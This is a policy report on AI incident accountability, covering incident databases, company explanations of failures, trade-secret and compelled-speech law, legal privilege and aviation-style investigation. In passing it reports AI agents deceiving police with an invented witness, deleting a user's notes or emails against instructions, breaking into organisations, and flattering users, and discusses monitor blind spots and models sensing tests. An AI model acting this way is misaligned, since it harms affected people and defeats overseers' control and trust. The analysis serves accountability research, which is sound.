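Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies monitor and investigate their systems. From a snapshot of 1,365 AIID incidents, they removed scams, misinformation and other less relevant cases, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search these for keywords. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought 456 of the incidents to light, and the companies' own monitoring only 24. In 91.5% of cases, the search for words about responsibility and investigation found no evidence of accountability structures.

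Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents complied at least partly with European monitoring rules, compared with 5.3% of the others. However, their software counted internal detection as one sign of compliance, so much of the gap may come from the scoring. They also note that only 24 incidents were internally detected, and that well-run companies may fix many failures before the public hears of them. They distinguish a lack of evidence of compliance from proven non-compliance. The study is better evidence of gaps in news reports than of failures by companies to follow the rules.

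Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations, courts and regulators responded to AI incidents. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and used a language model to extract every reported response. The model found responses in 6,902 articles. A second model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and rated 87% as faithful. Only 288 of roughly 24,000 labels (1.2%) were for outright denial or avoidance by the responsible party. This figure probably understates avoidance, because a company that says nothing to the press usually leaves nothing to label.

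Their classification groups root-cause analysis with audits and internal reviews under incident investigations. Their example is Microsoft's inquiry after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. Microsoft investigated the potential impact, which is a different question from why the exposure happened. Counting the entries in this category would therefore overestimate how often companies had looked for a cause. The researchers recorded only what the press reported, and did not verify that companies took the measures they promised or that those measures worked.

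Developers' own warnings are another possible source, since a failure the developer foresaw may be easier to explain. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates. The study compared the risks that developers did mention with the harms in 869 AIID incidents.

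| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Safety failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

Developers mostly worried about faults in the model and gave little attention to people who would misuse it. An AI system pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of both the developers' risks and the recorded harms. This comparison concerns types of harm and can't show what caused any particular one. It also predates the events of 2026. By the summer of 2026, Atherton had a separate group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which contained 11 of the 148 new incidents. Atherton was still processing several incidents from late July.

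### Inferring causes from news reports

A language model might be able to work out the cause of an incident when nobody has recorded it. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) was an early attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this method as a form of fault-tree analysis, in which an analyst starts with the failure and works back through the conditions that could have produced it, marking where several had to hold together and where any one would have been enough.

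A tree for the false tip in Philadelphia would have three branches, all necessary: the model had live internet access, nothing prevented it from submitting the form, and it was ready to invent a witness. The third branch would divide into alternatives, for example that the model took the page for an exercise or that it was willing to deceive the police. A language model could draw this whole tree from press reports, but it could not determine which alternative was true, because the reports do not contain the evidence. Such a tree is a useful list of things to investigate, and Mylius rightly presented the results as potential causes.

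Mylius's later work focuses less on causes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to sort every report in the AIID by type of risk and severity of harm. MIT's incident tracker, which uses the same database, now classifies incidents under five schemes without manual review. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test whether the labels can be trusted. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models interpret news reports as well as experts do.

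### How press coverage distorts the record

An incident reaches these databases only if someone outside the company notices it or the company discloses it, and a journalist finds it interesting enough to report. For the AIID, a volunteer or editor must also submit the story, which is nearly always in English. Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed the false homicide tip before the company disclosed it, so it would not have reached the databases without that disclosure.

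Editors' interests also shape the totals. The AIID's summer batch contained a large cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked back through the local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups its entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time, which measures journalists' attention rather than how often harm occurs.

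The distortion is worse for causes, because the most informative work happens in private. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal records, whereas lawsuits, fines and public statements are visible. A database entry without a cause is not evidence that the company failed to look for one. Anthropic may know exactly why Claude deleted the professor's notes, but other developers can't learn from any findings it hasn't published.

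*New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes a sample of 377 reports from open databases in aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other industries. The root-cause analyses were poor because they were too shallow, not feasible or inaccessible to the researchers. Even where regulation required such an analysis, open databases tended to be less informative than closed ones. A law requiring AI developers to publish the cause of a failure might produce similarly thin reports unless it also specified what they must contain.

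### Four companies explain a product failure

Some companies do publish causes. Four explanations from 2025 are useful to compare because they concern widely used products and each company named a specific cause. The selection is biased because it leaves out companies that never explained their failures.

The first explanation concerns the update of 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's account from early May, in which the company pointed to changes meant "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data". OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. It also admitted that it had released the update even though some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, because its formal tests and trials with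 users looked good. This is the only one of the four explanations that covers both training and the decision to release, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Two weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report the company's statement that someone had modified the system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) in a way that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the usual review. The company explained the change to the instructions well but not the organisational causes, since it did not say who had made the change or how that person had been able to. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, which gave outsiders a way to check later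 explanations of this kind.

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had added instructions to Grok's prompt. These included instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about causing offence. The company said it had identified the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the result. This counterfactual re-run is the right method, but xAI did not publish the number of runs or how often the behaviour occurred with and without each line.

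xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which its evidence did not establish. Removing the instructions may well have stopped the posts, but another model might have matched a user's tone without praising Hitler. Anthropic made a similar mistake a year later, when it first treated an open internet connection as a reason to think that its models were not at fault.

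In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on several weeks in which Claude gave worse answers than usual. The company found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, interfered with how the software picked the next piece of text. Anthropic gave dates for each fault and published fragments of code, including a short program that reproduced the compiler problem. It said it had been slow to find the faults because its tests had not detected the decline and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.

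| Failure | Stated cause | Level of explanation | Evidence shown | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Training changes that combined badly; a release despite testers' doubts | Training and the organisation's choices | A narrative, with no separate test of each change | No, not without the training records |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | Instructions | A description of the change | Not at the time; xAI then promised to publish its prompts |
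| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Outdated code that added instructions | Instructions and environment | The instructions, and a statement that tests had singled them out | Partly, by trying the same instructions on the model |
| Claude's worse answers, August to September 2025 | Three faults in the systems running the model | Environment | Dates, shares of requests affected, fragments of code | The compiler fault, yes; the rest, no |

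None of the four explanations included a finding from the model's activations. Anthropic's came closest to describing the model's computation, since the compiler fault directly changed which words Claude produced. But the engineers found the fault by testing software, without interpreting the model's internal representations. For these failures, a mechanistic report would have added little that the company needed to fix them.

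All four failures began soon after a change, which made them relatively easy to explain. Engineers could list the recent changes, reverse the likely ones and see whether the problem went away. Reversing a change is a rough test of whether it was a but-for cause, although the result can mislead if the company reverses several changes at once. This method also allowed the companies to explain the failures quickly. OpenAI and xAI published their accounts within about a week of the failure, while Anthropic took around six weeks from the first fault. These times would fit comfortably within a duty to send a short notification first and a causal report later.

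The method works less well for a tendency that has been in the model since its release. In February 2026, according to the AIID, an agent built with OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta researcher who had told it to stop. If no update came shortly before such an event, the developer has nothing to reverse. It would have to re-run the task under different conditions or compare versions of the model saved during training. Public accounts of product failures contain hardly any examples of companies doing either.

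## Trade secrets and security-sensitive findings

Companies publish little about how their training causes failures, partly because competitors would read it. A report that traced a failure to particular rewards and training exercises could show a rival how to train a similar model, and one that described a gap in a monitor could help someone exploit that gap. A developer may therefore object to explaining a failure even when it knows the cause. How strong that objection is depends on who would read the report and what it would have to contain.

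### What makes a finding a trade secret

US federal law protects business or technical information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. California's definition is similar, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also requires reasonable steps to protect the information and commercial value that comes from its secrecy, and it counts information as secret only if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such matters.

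Embarrassing information does not qualify as a trade secret merely because a company would like to hide it. A manager's decision to release a model despite a tester's doubts, for example, would usually be worth little to a competitor. But American trade-secret law can cover the results of long and expensive research showing that a process fails, because a rival that learned of them would save the expense. A finding that a certain kind of training exercise teaches agents to invent facts could be such a result. The most useful lesson in a report on a failure's causes may therefore be one that the developer can legitimately claim as a trade secret.

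A company can share a trade secret without losing it if the recipient has to keep it confidential. Companies share secrets this way with suppliers under contract, and they can do the same with a regulator that has a duty of confidentiality. Publication, by contrast, ends the secret permanently. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities, or even to the public, in the public interest. So a valid trade-secret claim is a good reason to control who sees a finding, but it doesn't give a company a general right to withhold the finding from a regulator.

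### What a mechanistic report would reveal

Whether a finding is a trade secret is a separate question from whether it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, whether or not anyone could make money from it. The table covers both questions for the main components of a mechanistic investigation.

| Item | Plausibly a trade secret? | Dangerous to publish? | What the report itself needs |
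|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the model's overall design) | Yes, unless already published | Rarely | The names of the parts examined |
| Weights | Yes, unless already released | Yes, because anyone could run a dangerous model without its safeguards | Nothing, if an investigator can inspect them |
| Training data | Often, especially the selection and cleaning | Sometimes, if it includes personal or hazardous material | A description of the suspected examples |
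| Reward design | Usually | Seldom | The rule that rewarded the wrong behaviour |
| Internal features | The exact values may be; a plain description rarely is | Sometimes, if the weights are public | What the state represents and what happened when researchers changed it |
| Safeguards | Partly | Yes, until the developer fixes the weakness | Which safeguard failed, and why |
| Transcripts | Partly, because rivals could train on the written reasoning | Often, because they may expose victims' systems or personal data | The passages that support the conclusion |

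A report needs only the findings and enough detail to show how well the evidence supports them. It can leave out the model's weights, which are the most valuable and dangerous item, and most of the other evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list about a dozen kinds of evidence that an investigator might collect, from training logs to the contents of a chip's memory.

The risk of publishing an internal feature depends largely on whether the model's weights are public. The direction that represents "this is a test", for example, is a list of numbers that is of almost no use to outsiders without the weights. If the weights are public, anyone could use the direction to change the model's behaviour, perhaps by suppressing its caution. A detailed account of how investigators detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested could also enter the training data of later models, although it is unclear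 how much difference this would make.

Reward design is the hardest case because the trade secret may itself be the cause of the failure. A developer could disclose that "a reward was badly specified" without revealing the secret, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

Much of a causal report is neither secret nor dangerous. That part usually includes the date, the sequence of events, the number of re-runs, how often the behaviour occurred under each condition, and the developer's confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic's September assessment gave re-run rates and disclosed that the company had dropped a type of training exercise from Mythos 5. The company evidently thought it was acceptable for competitors to know this.

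### The protections that already exist

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they must publish, such as safety frameworks and transparency reports. They may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can also be vague about why it removed something.

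Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*. State agencies must consider trade secrets and security. These protections are adequate for a report that gives only a date and a short description. A mechanistic report would need to go to fewer people, perhaps under a rule like the one SB 53 already applies to reports about internal use of frontier models, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

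Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 55 applies the same protection to what developers of the most capable models submit, including serious-incident reports. The deletion rule reduces the damage from a leak, but it may leave an authority with nothing to re-examine if later research casts doubt on an explanation it accepted.

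A report to a US federal agency would come under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the government. Until 2019, courts usually asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

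This makes a mechanistic report easy to protect, since developers already keep most of its contents private and an agency could promise confidentiality. It also makes it easy to withhold too much, because a developer would not have to show that releasing a particular finding would help a competitor.

### Whether compelled disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected to the agency's power to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

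The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data. If a disclosure was a taking, the company could claim compensation but could not normally stop the disclosure.

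A legislature can use this reasoning to reduce the risk by specifying from the start who will read a causal report and what the regulator may publish. Developers will then find it hard to say that they expected complete secrecy. The argument is weaker for models that already exist. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes this point about a different disclosure law, which covers models released before its enactment. Developers could also argue that the 1984 decision does not fully apply, because Monsanto received a licence to sell its products in return for its data, and a developer that has to explain an accident gets nothing comparable.

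A recent case suggests that such arguments will be hard to win, at least in the western states. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that requires drug makers to explain certain price increases to a state agency. The agency may publish even a trade secret if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drug makers' association, argued that any such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. All three judges rejected this challenge to the law as a whole, and the majority found that none of the usual factors supported it. PhRMA (2026) complained in a petition to the Supreme Court that, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a manufacturer could never bring such a claim.

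### Compelled speech and the xAI case

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts apply tests of different strictness. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest and fit it closely. Under intermediate scrutiny, which often applies to commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A more lenient test can apply when the government requires companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product.

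The Oregon case is a close parallel to mandatory causal reports because the state required companies to give "a narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind a price increase. The majority treated this information as commercial speech and upheld the requirement. It did not decide which of the two easier tests applied, since the law passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. Judge Bea dissented on this point, arguing that forcing companies to explain their pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech and could not survive strict scrutiny. A developer could make the same argument against having to explain why it released a model.

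According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to required reports to the government only if they demand a political or ideological statement. This favours confidential reports on the causes of a failure over published ones. A law would also be easier to defend if it required records, test results and a stated degree of confidence than if it made a developer declare that its model had "wanted" to deceive someone.

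A pending case could change the position. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics. The next day xAI published a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continued. He made four findings:

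- **Standing:** xAI could sue because it faced a credible threat of enforcement.
- **Taking of property:** xAI was unlikely to succeed on the complaint it had filed. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote the judge's acceptance that datasets "hypothetically" could be trade secrets and his objection to the company's "generalized, abstract" approach. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.
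- **Compelled speech:** The summaries were probably commercial speech, so intermediate scrutiny applied. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.
- **Vagueness:** The record was too thin to show that the law was unclear. As PPC Land notes, xAI had itself used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand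 information would end, which is a fair question about a list of topics that the statute leaves open-ended.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are concerned the appeal could reach beyond training data, because a broad ruling on compelled speech could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably have less effect on them. Opponents of the suit quoted in the article expect California to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents the institute's brief in the case, argues for a relaxed test whenever a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

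That argument would not cover every AI incident. Judge Bernal relied on the summaries being useful to people choosing between AI products, and the Ninth Circuit described the Oregon disclosures as information about drugs on sale. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was not on sale. A law requiring OpenAI to publicly explain that model's behaviour would need a different justification, such as public safety.

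### Layered disclosure

The usual answer to these objections is to give different readers different amounts of information. An inspector examines the full evidence on the developer's premises, the regulator receives a confidential report, other developers receive the technical lessons, and the public receives a summary.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of architecture, data and training objectives, including reward functions. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive reports of incidents and near-misses, and descriptions of safeguards. To prevent free-riding, developers would have to contribute information in order to receive any.

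The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. A method for making a model safer may also be a commercially valuable technique, and the paper gives no precise rule for deciding who should see it. The overlap affects any finding that attributes an incident to training, because the incident belongs in the shared category but the reward that caused it belongs in the category for governments only.

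Suppose the developer of the invented form-filling agent learns why it submitted a harmful form in 12% of re-runs. An outside supplier had sold the developer 3,000 training exercises that rewarded the agent for filling in every field and never for stopping. When the developer retrains a saved earlier version without these exercises, the rate falls to 2%. The developer also finds a direction in the original agent's activations that represents "this field must not stay empty". Ablating this direction cuts the rate of harmful submissions to 3%, while ablating random directions makes little difference. The company's monitor had missed the original submission because it did not read the contents of forms.

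**The inspector** sees the exercises, the reward code, the transcripts and both versions of the model, and can choose new tests to run. This is the only layer in which someone outside the company can fully check the finding. But the inspector depends on the developer's computers and on its honesty about which records exist, and cannot take the evidence away for colleagues to examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing the weights and datasets. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would let the inspector confirm later that nobody had substituted a different version, but it would not reveal a file the developer had never mentioned.

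The regulator reads about the supplier, the faulty reward, the retraining, the ablation and the monitor's blind spot, with the number of runs used to calculate each rate. It does not receive the weights or the exercises, so its staff cannot repeat the tests and have to rely on the inspector. They can still judge whether the reasoning makes sense, order a fix and compare the case with others.

Other developers learn that rewarding an agent for completing forms, but never for stopping, can make it submit things it should not. They can check their own exercises for this problem, and they know that removing such exercises helped in one case. They do not learn the exact reward or the supplier's name. Not knowing the supplier could be a serious loss, because they may have bought the same exercises. The regulator could require the supplier to warn its customers, which would protect the developer's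 reward design and still reach the companies most likely to have the problem.

**The public** learns that an agent sent a harmful form, that its training had rewarded filling in forms, and that retraining reduced the behaviour from 12% to 2% of test runs. The public summary can leave out the monitor's blind spot until the developer has fixed it, but it should include both rates, since neither is secret or dangerous. Saying only that the company had "addressed the issue" would hide that the agent still submitted the form in one test run out of 50.

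Layered disclosure therefore protects most of what a developer can reasonably want to keep secret, while still letting others learn much of the lesson from a failure. People who see less of the evidence mainly lose the ability to check the explanation.

Removing a developer's name from an incident report would give the developer limited protection. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised incident database run by NIST, but they also report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Anyone who knew roughly when an incident happened and what kind of agent was involved could often guess the company.

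### Leaks and redactions nobody can check

Each additional copy of a confidential report increases the risk of a leak. As a rough illustration, if each office holding a report had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three offices and about 18% with 20. Kolt and colleagues write that government recipients need, among other qualities, the ability to protect highly sensitive information, and that governments have yet to develop the combination of security, expertise, authority and independence.

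The consequences also depend on what leaks. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and copies may remain in use for years. If a description of a faulty reward leaked, the developer would lose some commercial advantage, but outsiders would not gain a dangerous model. It makes sense for developers to keep the evidence that would do the most damage if leaked on their own premises, and to write the regulator's copy assuming that it may eventually leak.

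Companies also tend to claim too much secrecy. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. The industry group PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The state had never published anything a company had claimed as a trade secret, though it could do so in the public interest. Some of the claims were surely valid, but Oregon's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that everything one manufacturer had marked as secret was available from public sources such as its press releases and regulatory filings, Courthouse News reported. An agency with thousands of claims to review may accept them all.

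AI regulators would have less information for challenging a secrecy claim, because few of them know what the leading developers have independently discovered. They could follow Judge Bernal in rejecting general assertions. For each redaction, a developer would have to identify the specific secret and explain to the regulator what a competitor could do with it. A developer could not hide the fact that training had caused the failure just by saying that its training methods are confidential.

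Readers of the public version still cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a valuable reward formula or a warning that managers ignored. An inspector who has seen the evidence could compare the full and redacted versions and state publicly whether the redactions change the conclusion. The developer could also publish a hash of the full report on the day of filing, so that any later alteration would be detectable. Under SB 53, an unnecessary redaction in a document the law requires would be a violation, and frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for critical-incident risks who report a suspected violation to the attorney general.

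Security redactions should have a review date, because the danger often ends once every affected organisation has fixed the weakness. A trade secret has no fixed expiry date, so a developer could omit the cause of a failure from the public version for as long as the information remained secret and valuable.

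## Liability, candour and the experience of other industries

A developer may also hold back an explanation because it could help someone sue. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need this information to prevent similar failures, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it as evidence against the company.

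In its September assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic admitted that it had been a mistake to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in respecting limits. Other developers can learn from that admission, but a lawyer for one of the organisations that Mythos 5 broke into could also use it. In many American states, someone suing over a defective design has to show that a safer alternative was feasible, and Anthropic had already built a candidate, the version with the exercises. The admission makes such a claim easier to bring, though the claim could still fail because that version did only slightly better on alignment tests and courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product.

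Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already prevents plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Many courts do not extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so it gives developers more protection for retraining a model than for explaining why the model failed.

### Legal privilege over an investigation

Companies often put lawyers in charge of an investigation to protect it from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts. A transcript does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it, although the lawyer's analysis of it may be privileged.

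The leading dispute over data breaches concerns the American bank Capital One. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of 106 million applicants, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. People suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. Mandiant had a contract for this kind of work before the breach. The bank had also given the report to many employees, its board, four federal regulators and its auditor, according to LexBlog. A district judge upheld the order on 25 June 2020 (National Law Review).

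Even so, the magistrate refused to order the release of materials related to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. Other courts have been more protective. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites a 2017 case about a breach at the credit bureau Experian as taking a more flexible approach. In October 2025 a federal appeals court protected two internal investigations into a bribery scheme at the utility FirstEnergy. Wachtell Lipton (2025) reads the decision as protecting investigations that lawyers direct for a clear legal purpose, even if the company also uses the results in business decisions. According to A&O Shearman (2025), showing such material to auditors does not by itself end work-product protection.

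A legally required causal report would probably fail the Capital One test, because the developer would have to write it whether or not anyone sued. The same could apply to a root-cause analysis that a developer had promised in its published safety framework. A cautious developer might therefore run two investigations, a brief one for the regulator and a thorough one under its lawyers' control. Most federal appeals courts also hold that a company loses privilege against everyone else if it voluntarily shows privileged material to an agency, so developers have another reason to tell the regulator as little as possible.

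Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that lawyers change what investigators write. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how the pursuit of confidentiality affects the response to a breach. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), they concluded that lawyers limit and shape the documents that a company's staff and consultants produce, which often undermines the long-term security of the lawyers' clients and of society. The law firm Faegre Drinker adds that the Capital One ruling arguably discourages companies from working with forensic firms on prevention, because the bank's existing relationship with such a firm helped to defeat its claim. AI developers that have standing agreements with outside evaluators could face the same problem.

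### The inquiries that followed the disclosures of 2026

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve 11 categories of material and warned of court sanctions if it did not. Several categories quote OpenAI's post about the breach. Another covers "any internal review, internal investigation, or public statements" about it. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026).

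Letters like this can also help investigators. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep everything relating to the unreleased model involved, which could well include its weights. American companies that expect a lawsuit also have a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence. The threat of liability discourages a company from writing a candid analysis, but it also makes it riskier to delete the records that others could use to write one.

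OpenAI also drew criticism when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August. Casar replied that the answer was insufficient because the company had not released its logs, and that the information it did give revealed "significant security errors".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, began an inquiry in the summer. By mid-October it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies had received similar demands. No later step appears to have become public by early December.

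The FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the agency can act against deceptive practices. If a company records in an internal report that a safeguard failed, but advertises in the same month that it worked, the report becomes evidence of deception. Curi adds that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

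The European Commission has gone less far. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings may fail because of the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

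These cases do not show that candour got the companies into trouble. Hugging Face had detected the breach and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret by staying silent. The inquiries have not stopped disclosure either. Anthropic published its account of the false homicide tip about a week after the FTC said it was investigating the company, and its study of the UK AISI incident about a week after the subpoenas became public. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have disclosed more if nobody had been investigating.

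### When concealment is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how badly a small fine can fail to produce candour. Suppose that a developer learns that its managers ignored a warning, and that disclosing this would cost it $100 million in settlements. If it leaves the finding out, there is a 20% chance that the finding will emerge anyway, in which case it will pay the settlements plus a fine F for concealment. The expected cost of concealment is then

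0.2 × ($100 million + F)

Disclosure is cheaper only if the fine, F, is more than $400 million. New York and Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million for a repeat violation, which would make the expected cost of concealment about $21 million. The maximum European fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed $400 million for a company with revenue above about $13 billion. These figures leave out reputation, criminal penalties and the consciences of the people involved, all of which favour disclosure.

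A legislature could instead reduce the cost of disclosure. If a safe harbour reduced the settlements to $20 million for a developer that reported candidly, but left them at $100 million for one caught concealing a failure's causes, disclosure would cost no more than concealment even without a fine. The incentive depends on developers losing the protection if they hide something.

A developer can also avoid an awkward finding by not investigating. Fines for concealment and protection for candour do little to prevent this, which is an argument for requiring developers to investigate failures as well as report what they find.

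### How aviation separates causes from blame

In aviation, the people who investigate the causes of accidents cannot punish anyone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and manufacturers. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and records, and question witnesses. It determines an accident's "probable cause" and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. Wei and Heim say that this lack of regulatory authority, along with protection from political pressure and a role for outside experts, has made companies more willing to cooperate.

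The manufacturer usually takes part in the inquiry as a "party". It supplies engineers who know the aircraft, and in return learns early about any danger to its other aircraft. It may not send lawyers or insurers to represent it. It can propose findings, but only the board decides on the cause. The board can also discipline a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, it restricted Boeing's access to information about an accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight, because the company had given journalists unreleased details and speculated about the cause.

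This arrangement would suit AI well, because an outside investigator will often need the developer's researchers to explain how they trained a model. METR's review of Anthropic has some of the same features, but Anthropic could refuse to extend it, whereas Boeing cannot end an NTSB investigation.

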